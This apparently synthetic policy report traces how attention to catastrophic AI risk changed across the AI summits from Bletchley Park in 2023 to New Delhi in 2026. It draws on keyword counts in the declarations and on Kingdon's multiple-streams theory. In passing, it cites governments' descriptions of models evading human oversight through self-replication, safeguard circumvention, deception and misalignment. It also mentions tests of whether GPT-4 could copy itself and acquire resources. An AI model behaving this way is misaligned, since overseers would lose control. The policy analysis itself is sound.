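# Why international attention to catastrophic AI risk rises and fades across summits

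## The AI summits and the risk they were set up to discuss

The AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers and technology executives discuss artificial intelligence. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland plans to hold a fifth summit in Geneva in June 2027. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the "safe development of frontier AI". Later hosts broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use, public services and poorer countries' access to the technology, and the original subject became a smaller part of it.

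### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of models it covers changes every few months. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses a similar definition, describing highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems that could do comparable harm. Read literally, this definition fixes the threshold at the capabilities of November 2023, which many ordinary models now exceed.

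Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that frontier AI causes mass harm. The harm could come through misuse, when people deliberately use a model to cause it, or through loss of control, when a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Ministers gave examples of both in Seoul in May 2024, in a statement that appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their example of misuse was a model that gives a non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, real help in making a chemical or biological weapon. Their example of loss of control was a model that evades human oversight, for instance by replicating itself without permission.

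Journalists often describe the risk in stronger terms than the governments did. Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, described the Bletchley meeting as centred on "existential risks", a term that usually means threats to the survival of humanity. The governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which also covers less extreme events. A pandemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe even if humanity recovered.

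Much of what people call AI safety falls outside this definition. Biased hiring software, deepfakes and the electricity use of data centres are real problems, and the summits have discussed such issues from the start, but none is a route to mass harm in the sense meant here. The summits do not cover military AI. A footnote limits the 2025 Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

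### The four summits so far

| Official name | Date | Host | Main document | States that adopted it | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 at the summit; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | No attending state |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | 10 (leaders); 27 (ministers) | China, at the ministers' session |
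| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 57 on 11 February 2025; 58 on a second, undated list | United States, United Kingdom |
| AI Impact Summit | Week of 16 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 86 on 21 February 2026; 89 by 24 February | None of the United States, China or the United Kingdom |

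The figures are for states alone. The European Union also adopted every one of these documents.

Published totals of signatories for Paris and New Delhi differ, mostly because people counted different things on different days. The French presidency's list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), numbers the states up to 58 but includes Estonia twice, so the total on the summit's last day was 57. The copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which brings the total to 58. Reuters reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill quoted the Élysée as expecting that more countries might sign in the hours after the event. The French list also includes UN bodies, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face, for a total of 73 lines.

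More countries joined India's declaration after the summit had closed. On 21 February 2026 the country's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had joined, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The widely reported total of 91 therefore consists of 89 countries and the two organisations. An official copy, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between 21 and 24 February.

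The organisers of the Seoul summit invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, so it had no opportunity to sign the leaders' declaration. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), lists China among the participants in the ministers' meeting but not among the governments that adopted the ministerial statement.

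In Paris, the two countries that did not endorse the declaration were the United States and Britain, which had started the series. Britain cited the national interest, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, and the United States gave no immediate reason. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, so roughly thirty had not endorsed the declaration by 24 February. Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both adopted the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the New Delhi list. A country's absence from the list is weak evidence that it refused, since its government may not have got round to endorsing the declaration.

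### Volunteer hosts and voluntary texts

The summits are not based on a treaty and have no permanent secretariat to prepare each meeting and follow up on the last one. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published a week before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the series an "improvised sequence" and urged governments to give it a more formal structure. They made recommendations on matters that governments had not settled in advance: who should host, what form a secretariat should take, whom to invite, how to set the agenda and how often to meet.

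Countries volunteer to host the summits. At Bletchley Park, participants agreed to meet every six months, with South Korea and then France as the next hosts. The Seoul summit took place on schedule, but Paris came nearly nine months after Seoul, New Delhi came a year after Paris, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced in July 2026 that the Geneva summit will be held on 21 and 22 June 2027.

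The host names the summit, sets its themes and pays for much of it. France chose five themes, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025): AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. It drew on a steering committee of some thirty countries and international institutions. For Geneva, the Swiss government has set the strategic direction itself and budgeted nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The subject of the summits can therefore change when the host changes, without any government proposing to drop the old one.

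The documents are not binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the declaration "a nonbinding agreement", and the initiatives the declaration mentions are also voluntary. EU officials treated the Paris statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) also shows that member states finished voting on the statement by correspondence on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Officials must therefore have settled most of the wording before any leader reached Paris.

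A lapsed promise best shows the effect of this looseness. In Seoul, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, though its signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. No government had broken a legal obligation, and no secretariat was responsible for returning the unfinished work to the agenda.

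Companies have attended the summits alongside governments from the beginning. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that on the second day at Bletchley Park, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from ten firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session in Seoul, where 16 organisations issued their own pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Korea Times (2024) summarised these as a promise that, if the companies cannot reduce the risks, they will not develop highly advanced AI that humans cannot control.

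Including the companies in the summits makes practical sense because they build the models and know most about them, but it also has critics. Apar Gupta, who directs the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in India, told Krishnan that the design of the New Delhi summit "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments".

Attendance has also grown, from 100 at Bletchley Park to over 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The New Delhi figure is not really comparable with the others, because India was the first host to admit people without an invitation.

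The United Nations runs its own meetings on AI, separate from the summit series that began at Bletchley Park. The two are easy to confuse, particularly as several of the UN meetings take place in Geneva. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met there for the first time in July 2026, with participants from more than 170 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also holds its AI for Good summit there.

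### What leaders discuss

In political science, an agenda is the set of problems that leaders and officials give serious attention to at a given time. "Attention" can mean what the public and the media discuss, what leaders discuss among themselves, or what governments decide and pay for.

News coverage of AI risk and government work on it can move in different directions. CSIS noted that Seoul drew fewer participants than Bletchley Park and somewhat less news coverage. Yet in the same period Japan, South Korea and Canada followed Britain and the United States in announcing AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced models. Governments were hiring staff to work on the problem, but anyone who followed only the headlines would have concluded that interest was falling.

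This report is mainly about what leaders discuss. The best evidence is the declarations they endorse, the meetings they choose to attend, and what they say there. Declarations are imperfect evidence because they contain only what every endorsing government will accept. A topic can disappear from them because a few governments objected to it, even if others still worry about it in private.

Catastrophic AI risk was the reason for holding the first summit in November 2023. In February 2026, the largest meeting of the series ended with a declaration that does not mention misuse, loss of control or catastrophic harm. By September 2026 the subject was back before world leaders, largely in other forums. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Executives of three leading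 AI companies also briefed the UN Security Council amid warnings that AI could escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). AI models became steadily more capable throughout these three years, so the size of the danger alone does not explain why leaders' attention dipped in the middle.

Two theories that long predate the summits are relevant to this puzzle. The economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem surges and then declines over five stages while the problem remains. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act on an issue when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together, which became known as the theory of multiple streams.

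## How the summit declarations changed, measured in their own words

The words "risk" and "safety" appear 30 times in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and not once in the New Delhi declaration of 2026. Most of the drop had happened by the Paris summit of February 2025, so later events cannot explain it.

### Counting words in the Bletchley Declaration

A simple measure of how much a declaration deals with catastrophic risk is how often it uses the words "risk", "safety", "catastrophic" and "control". Plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" count, while titles, section headings and lists of countries do not. Counting uses per 1,000 words puts short and long texts on the same scale.

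The body of the Bletchley Declaration, in the UK government version, has 1,135 words. "Risk" appears 18 times, or 15.9 times per thousand words, and "safety" appears 12 times, or 10.6 per thousand. "Control" appears twice and "catastrophic" once.

In context, ten of the 18 uses of "risk" concern frontier AI, including the risks that governments feared from "intentional misuse". The other eight refer to AI in general or to lesser harms such as disinformation. Both uses of "control" are in the phrase "issues of control", which the governments linked to whether AI systems act as people intend. Another reader might classify a few of these uses differently, so the split is less certain than the totals.

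### The fall and the return

Two statements from autumn 2026 are useful comparisons, although neither belongs to the summit series. The President of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with Norway's prime minister in September. The Élysée calls the second statement, from November, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while Government.nl calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). "Paris Call" is harder to confuse with the statement from the 2025 Paris summit.

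| Text | Words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Catastrophic" | "Control" | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.8) | 33 (29.1) |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 682 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.7) | 0 | 0 | 12 (17.6) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 1,771 | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 0 | 0 | 42 (23.7) |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 796 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 | 0 | 5 (6.3) |
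| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *For comparison:* Call for Control, September 2026 | 238 | 5 (21.0) | 3 (12.6) | 0 | 1 (4.2) | 9 (37.8) |
| *For comparison:* Paris Call, November 2026 | 877 | 13 (14.8) | 4 (4.6) | 0 | 4 (4.6) | 21 (23.9) |

The figures in brackets are uses per thousand words. Word totals can vary slightly depending on how hyphens, headings and symbols are counted. Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* gives the length of the Paris summit statement as 799 words, three more than the total above, but the difference doesn't change the rates.

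At Seoul, the ministers' statement was far more specific about risk than the leaders' declaration of the day before. The leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. It uses "risk" four times, always in a general sense, and two of those uses are in the phrase "risk-based". The Australian government copy of the ministers' statement contains the phrase "severe risks" six times, mostly about what frontier models might be able to do. A few of the keyword matches in that statement, such as "social safety nets", are unrelated to AI safety.

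The four words appear at a rate of 22.0 in the two Seoul texts combined and 6.3 in the Paris summit statement nine months later, a fall of more than two-thirds. The few uses that remain in the Paris statement are weak. It uses "risk" once, for the risk that AI poses to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. One of its four uses of "safety" is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and another describes past cooperation. "Frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley Declaration but not at all in the Paris or New Delhi texts.

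The vocabulary returns in the autumn 2026 statements. The very high rate for the Call for Control needs some caution, because the text has only 238 words and one extra use of a word adds 4.2 to the rate. The Paris Call is longer, so its rate is steadier, and it is close to the rate for the Seoul ministers' statement. Neither of the 2026 statements contains the word "catastrophic", which appears only once in all seven texts.

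### "Potential security aspects"

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, pointed out after the New Delhi summit that its declaration does not use "risk" or "safety". The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains none of the four words in the table, nor "misuse", "harm", "threat" or "safe". It also names none of the three earlier summits. The ministry now lists 90 countries as endorsers, one more than in late February.

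The declaration comes closest to the original subject in half a sentence: "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Bologa shortened this to "potential security aspects remain important", which slightly changes the meaning. The governments wrote that it was important to understand these aspects better, without specifying them. The sentence goes on to mention "the importance of security in AI systems", so the drafters may have meant protecting AI systems from attackers as much as protecting people from AI.

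A very similar sentence appears in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". The New Delhi sentence has "security aspects" instead of "risks" and "remains important" instead of "especially urgent", and it omits the ways to address them. The resemblance may be accidental, since diplomats reuse stock phrases, but the two sentences fairly summarize how much the language changed.

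News coverage made the New Delhi declaration sound more specific than it is. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, described the declaration as striking a cautious tone on safety risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of these three. The report also quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises", and the text does use the word "voluntary" ten times.

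The drafters had settled this language before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft circulated on 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration's preamble. It already lacks all four words and has the same sentence on security aspects. India published the final version a day late, on 21 February, to gain more signatures, but apart from the list of endorsers it differs from the draft only in corrections to spelling and grammar. The cover note calls the draft "revised", however, so an earlier version may have contained the missing words.

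### What became of loss of control

The ministers at Seoul gave the fullest account of loss of control in any of the four summits' texts, but they never used the word "control", so counting that word gives a misleading picture of their statement. Besides self-replication, they listed "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception" as ways a model might evade human oversight. They also wrote of the "necessity" of preventing misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

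The Paris and New Delhi texts contain neither the word nor the idea. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "human-centric" and "trustworthy", and the New Delhi signatories wanted it to "serve humanity". These are aims for AI in general, and neither text considers what would happen if people could no longer direct an AI system.

The idea returned in plain terms in September 2026, when the leaders wrote in the Call for Control that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Paris Call was the first of the seven texts to contain the phrase "loss of control", which it lists among the risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment". Developers who signed it also promised to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training. The Paris Call uses "control" four times, but only two of those uses are about controlling AI. The other two are in the title of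 the September call and the phrase "within their control".

When the Finnish president's office published the Call for Control, which is mainly about risk, leaders or ministers from 20 countries had signed it. Sixteen of those countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk, seven months earlier.

Some of those governments may have become more worried in the meantime. But the New Delhi text had to be acceptable to about ninety countries, including the United States and China, while the September call needed only the governments that already agreed with it. Part of the rise in the table therefore comes from a change in who signed, and the texts cannot show how large that part is.

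### How a promise to monitor became a note

An early draft of the Paris summit statement promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul, according to Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, published by the news service MLex. In the final text, the signatories only "note" those commitments. Hersey also reported that the statement no longer mentioned the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

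Monitoring the commitments would have required someone to check whether companies and governments were keeping their promises, while noting them only acknowledges that they exist. A commentary from eTrade for all, a development partnership, said the chosen verb "falls just short of ignoring".

That judgement is a little harsh, because the leaders in Seoul also used "note" for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies announced at that summit. In New Delhi, governments used "take note" six times about the summit's own initiatives. The final Paris wording therefore left the commitments with about the same standing as before, but the plan to follow up on them disappeared during drafting.

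Hersey did not date the early draft, but the change must have happened by 30 January 2025, because a full draft of that date in Transformer's *Leaked* already has "we note the voluntary commitments". The Council of the EU (2025) records that the European Commission showed drafts to officials from member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the final version on 4 February. The copy that the Council's General Secretariat circulated on 7 February has the same wording on the commitments. A sentence about other international forums differs between the January and February copies, so the negotiators were still editing the statement, but they did not change the passage on safety.

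The promise of monitoring had therefore gone at least eleven days before the summit opened. US Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which played down AI safety, came too late to be the cause. Earlier American pressure is possible, since the Trump administration had taken office on 20 January. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text refers to the environment and the UN, so the organisers did not fully meet those conditions. Existential risk was already missing from the 30 January draft. The drafts do not show who removed the promise of monitoring, or why.

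### Speeches at the United Nations

A second measure of attention comes from the General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders and ministers at the UN General Assembly. Governments write their own speeches, so a mention of AI depends less on a host country's choices than it does in the summit texts.

At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, compared with five in 2022. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave these figures in his closing speech. Shang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, that more delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights.

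Two months later, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported a higher figure from the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. The two numbers probably cover different things, because Rahman counted delegations in the General Debate, while Gill was speaking of the whole "high-level week", which includes other meetings, such as a Security Council session on AI. Neither official explained the difference. The figure of 128 is better for comparisons because the total number of speeches is known.

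The rise began well before 2026. Digital Watch, an observatory that follows digital policy, found AI in 39 speeches in 2023. It described this as a sharp increase over the year before and attributed it mainly to the launch of ChatGPT. Its staff may have counted differently from the UN, so the three figures of 5, 39 and 128 show the direction of change more reliably than its rate. The figures also omit 2024 and 2025, when the summits turned away from risk, so they cannot show whether attention at the UN dipped as well.

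A speech that mentions AI may not discuss catastrophe. In 2023, digital technology of every kind made up only 2.51% of the text of all the speeches, so many mentions of AI must have been brief. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of passages from that year's debate, ranges from Israel's and Britain's calls for serious global action to a dismissive speech from Malta.

Two years later, many speakers were more interested in AI as a tool for development. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* reports that Egypt asked for better access to AI for developing countries and that Singapore described it as a potential force for good. The Philippines spoke of both promise and "profound risks". Each of these speeches would add one to a count of mentions.

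The 2026 total also combines opposite positions. According to *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026), President Trump promised to encourage faster development, while Brazil and Spain urged restraint. Still, there is some evidence that the content had changed along with the numbers. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes Rahman's remark that questions of control, accountability and fair access had been prominent. However, no published figure shows how many of the 128 delegations raised control of AI.

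### Limits of the word counts

Counting words in summit speeches would have the same problem. According to Hersey, Vance told the Paris audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which a simple count would record as a mention of safety.

The rates also depend on which documents are counted. The Seoul leaders attached an annex on cooperation in safety research that uses the word "safety" 14 times. The table omits the annex because it is a separate statement, and including it would make the leaders look much more concerned with safety. Company pledges are also separate documents, so the Frontier AI Safety Commitments affect the Seoul rates only through a single mention.

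Technical work can also continue when a declaration doesn't mention it. Seoul's ministers had looked forward to a final version of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI before the next summit. The scientists delivered it just before Paris. It was the most substantial piece of safety work connected with the Paris summit, but the summit's statement does not mention it.

Under the first of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, companies will gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The pledges' title can mislead because it sounds like a sequel to the safety commitments from Seoul.

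## How the risk reached leaders in 2023: problems, proposals and politics

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and asked them to apply a light touch. Ten weeks later, on 7 June, it announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. No company had released a model more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 between the two announcements. Kingdon developed the multiple streams framework to explain shifts like this, when a government suddenly takes up a problem that specialists have discussed for years.

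### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon set out the theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how health and transport issues reached the US federal government. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. He wanted to know why officials take some subjects seriously and ignore others.

His answer begins with leaders' limited time and the many ways they can see the same situation. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, call the second difficulty ambiguity. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. A minister in early 2023 could see ChatGPT as an export opportunity, a threat to jobs, a copyright dispute or an early sign of something dangerous, and more data about the model would not have settled which view was right.

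Kingdon divided political activity into three streams. In the problem stream, people notice conditions and argue that government should do something about them. In his account, people put up with conditions such as bad weather, and a condition becomes a problem only once they think someone ought to act. Officials learn about conditions from statistics, from the results of existing programmes and from focusing events.

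In the policy stream, specialists (civil servants, academics and researchers) circulate, combine and revise proposals until a few look workable. According to Herweg and colleagues, a proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values and could win a majority.

The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood", Kingdon's term for what politicians believe the public wants.

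The streams run separately because they involve different people and follow different timetables. Elections happen whether or not anyone has a good proposal, and specialists keep refining their favourite ideas when no politician is interested. Proposals also have to come first because policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to design a response from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). In much policymaking, therefore, people start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to.

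Critics doubt that the streams are independent. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a conceptual device, and that the streams only need to behave as if they were separate. Even this weaker claim fits the events of 2023 imperfectly, because several people were active in more than one stream.

### How policy windows open and close

A policy window can open in the problem stream, when a crisis occurs or a statistic gets much worse and draws attention, or in the politics stream, when a government or the public mood changes. A better proposal belongs to the policy stream and cannot open a window. Policy entrepreneurs, whom Kingdon compared to surfers waiting for a big wave, spend time, money and reputation preparing for a window they cannot open themselves.

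Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises several reasons from his book why windows close. People may believe they have dealt with the problem, or conclude that nothing will come of their efforts. The crisis may pass, an important person may leave, or the specialists may fail to agree on a single proposal. The first reason is awkward for summit planners, because a successful meeting can itself give the impression that governments have the problem under control. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone has used them.

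Kingdon also distinguished the list of subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of those they are about to decide on. A change in either the problem stream or the politics stream can be enough to put a subject on the first list, but reaching the second usually requires all three streams. Leaders can therefore talk a great deal about catastrophic AI risk without being close to a decision.

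### Applying the theory beyond one government

Kingdon studied one national government with a president and regular elections. Other scholars have since adapted his theory to parliamentary systems, the European Union and autocracies. One of them, Åsa Knaggård, introduced the term "problem broker" for a person who persuades policymakers that a condition is a problem, whether or not that person offers a solution. Herweg and colleagues add that a proposal needs a "political entrepreneur", someone in an elected leadership position, such as a minister, who supports it and tries to assemble a majority.

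In autocracies, they expect problem brokers to come mostly from the leader's circle or the bureaucracy, since outsiders cannot easily use the media to force an issue. Open letters and newspaper interviews may help explain why Britain called the Bletchley summit, but they are therefore a weaker explanation of why China accepted the invitation and attended.

*How Climate‐Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010* (Jakobsson, 2021) also applies the theory to the UN, looking at how it took up the issue of people who move because of climate change. Specialists had treated the subject as a technical matter since the 1980s. In 2007 it rose sharply on the international agenda, and for a short period it was among the most emphasised consequences of climate change. The rise coincided with growing interest in climate change as a security issue. This is a reasonably close precedent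 for AI risk, since an old specialist concern gained attention quickly once diplomats connected it to something they already cared about.

Kingdon's theory still fits international meetings imperfectly, because they have no common electorate and no single government. Sunak could call a summit on his own authority, and Kingdon's three streams describe that decision fairly well. They describe the declaration less well, because 28 governments, each with its own domestic politics, had to accept the text.

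### The problem stream: warnings without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Cheung (2024) observed in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that the models' abilities surprised even some experts. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, another of those researchers, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers.

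On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates British concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012, when deep learning began to produce impressive results. Politicians heard the argument and mostly set it aside. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Boris Johnson joked about "pink-eyed terminators" at the UN in 2019, but no policy followed directly. The government's 2021 AI strategy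 focused mainly on bias, transparency and jobs, though a section near the end proposed work on catastrophic risks.

In Kingdon's terms, catastrophic AI risk was a condition in 2018 and had become a problem by the summer of 2023, although no disaster had happened in between. By then the public could try the technology for themselves, and some of the people issuing warnings were building it.

### The policy stream: proposals already on the shelf

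The idea of an AI summit predated the concern about catastrophic risk that Bletchley addressed. Ritchie and colleagues report that the same Lords committee proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to discuss the ethical use of AI. The proposal is strikingly similar to Bletchley, but this doesn't prove that Sunak's advisers took the idea from the committee, since someone in government could easily have thought of a summit independently.

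An international scientific panel was also a familiar proposal. Canada and France had announced one in 2018, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Their plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a broader and less scientific body.

Model testing was newer. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside researchers check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several laboratories and universities published a general plan for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

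There were also more demanding proposals. The pause letter called for a halt to training, and on 16 May Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The Bletchley Declaration included neither proposal. The survival criteria plausibly explain why. Testing, a scientific report and a summit were cheap, needed no new law and let the companies continue their work. A government that had just promised "pro-innovation" regulation was unlikely to propose a pause, which would have stopped that work.

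### The politics stream: Britain's place after Brexit

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, nearly three years after Britain left the European Union. For some time, his party had been presenting technology regulation as a benefit of leaving. In 2021 Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible for digital policy, wrote that Britain had "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation".

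By the spring of 2023, governments were negotiating about AI. In May, the G7 countries, including Britain, agreed in Hiroshima to begin a joint process on generative AI. On 31 May, American and European officials discussed a voluntary code of conduct at the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, where Britain had no seat. A summit on AI safety would give Britain its own meeting.

Sunak said on 12 June that he wanted Britain to become "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". This is better evidence of how he wanted to present the project than of why he started it. He may have been sincerely worried about the risk, and both that worry and a wish for influence would have favoured the same decision. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It could convene others without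 those advantages.

### How the streams came together, June to November 2023

| Date | Step | People most involved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit during Sunak's visit to Washington | Rishi Sunak |
| 12 June | Sunak says three companies will give Britain early or priority access to models for safety research | Sunak; Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 18 June | Britain appoints a chair for its Foundation Model Taskforce | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor |
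| 24 August | Britain announces the venue and the dates | Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a senior official, Sunak's representatives for the summit |
| 4 September | Britain publishes five objectives, the first being a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI | Clifford and Black |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI safety institute and proposes an international panel of experts | Sunak |
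| 1–2 November | Governments adopt the Bletchley Declaration and support a scientific report | Sunak; Yoshua Bengio, who agrees to lead the report |

The taskforce is the clearest example of an existing solution being applied to a new problem. The government announced it in April with £100 million, and said its purpose was largely to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI. Under Hogarth, who had warned in the Financial Times that same month about a race towards "God-like AI", the taskforce concentrated on the dangers of advanced models. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its work then passed to the AI safety institute.

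Hogarth, Clifford and Black best fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs, because they connected the warnings to testing and diplomacy over several months. Sunak was the political entrepreneur. He also responded to the main political objection, which was about inviting China's government, by arguing in his October speech that a serious strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers.

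As this list shows, the streams were only weakly independent. Bengio helped to define the problem and then led one of the solutions. The company heads signed the extinction statement, met Sunak and supplied the models for testing. Hogarth moved from public warnings to a government post in about two months. Kingdon allowed for people who work in more than one stream, but here the overlap was so large that "joining the streams" may overstate the difficulty. A fairly small group of people who already knew one another had both defined the problem and prepared the solutions.

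### Rival accounts of who caused the summit

PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* says the campaign group originally aimed to persuade one government to hold such a meeting, and that Britain announced the summit "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The group names no minister or official it persuaded, so its claim rests on timing. By its own count, the protest took place in early May, after the pause letter and in the same weeks as Hinton's departure from Google and the company heads' meeting with Sunak. The announcement followed those events too, so the timing is no better evidence for the protest's influence than for theirs. The protests may have added to public concern, but this account does not show that they changed the decision.

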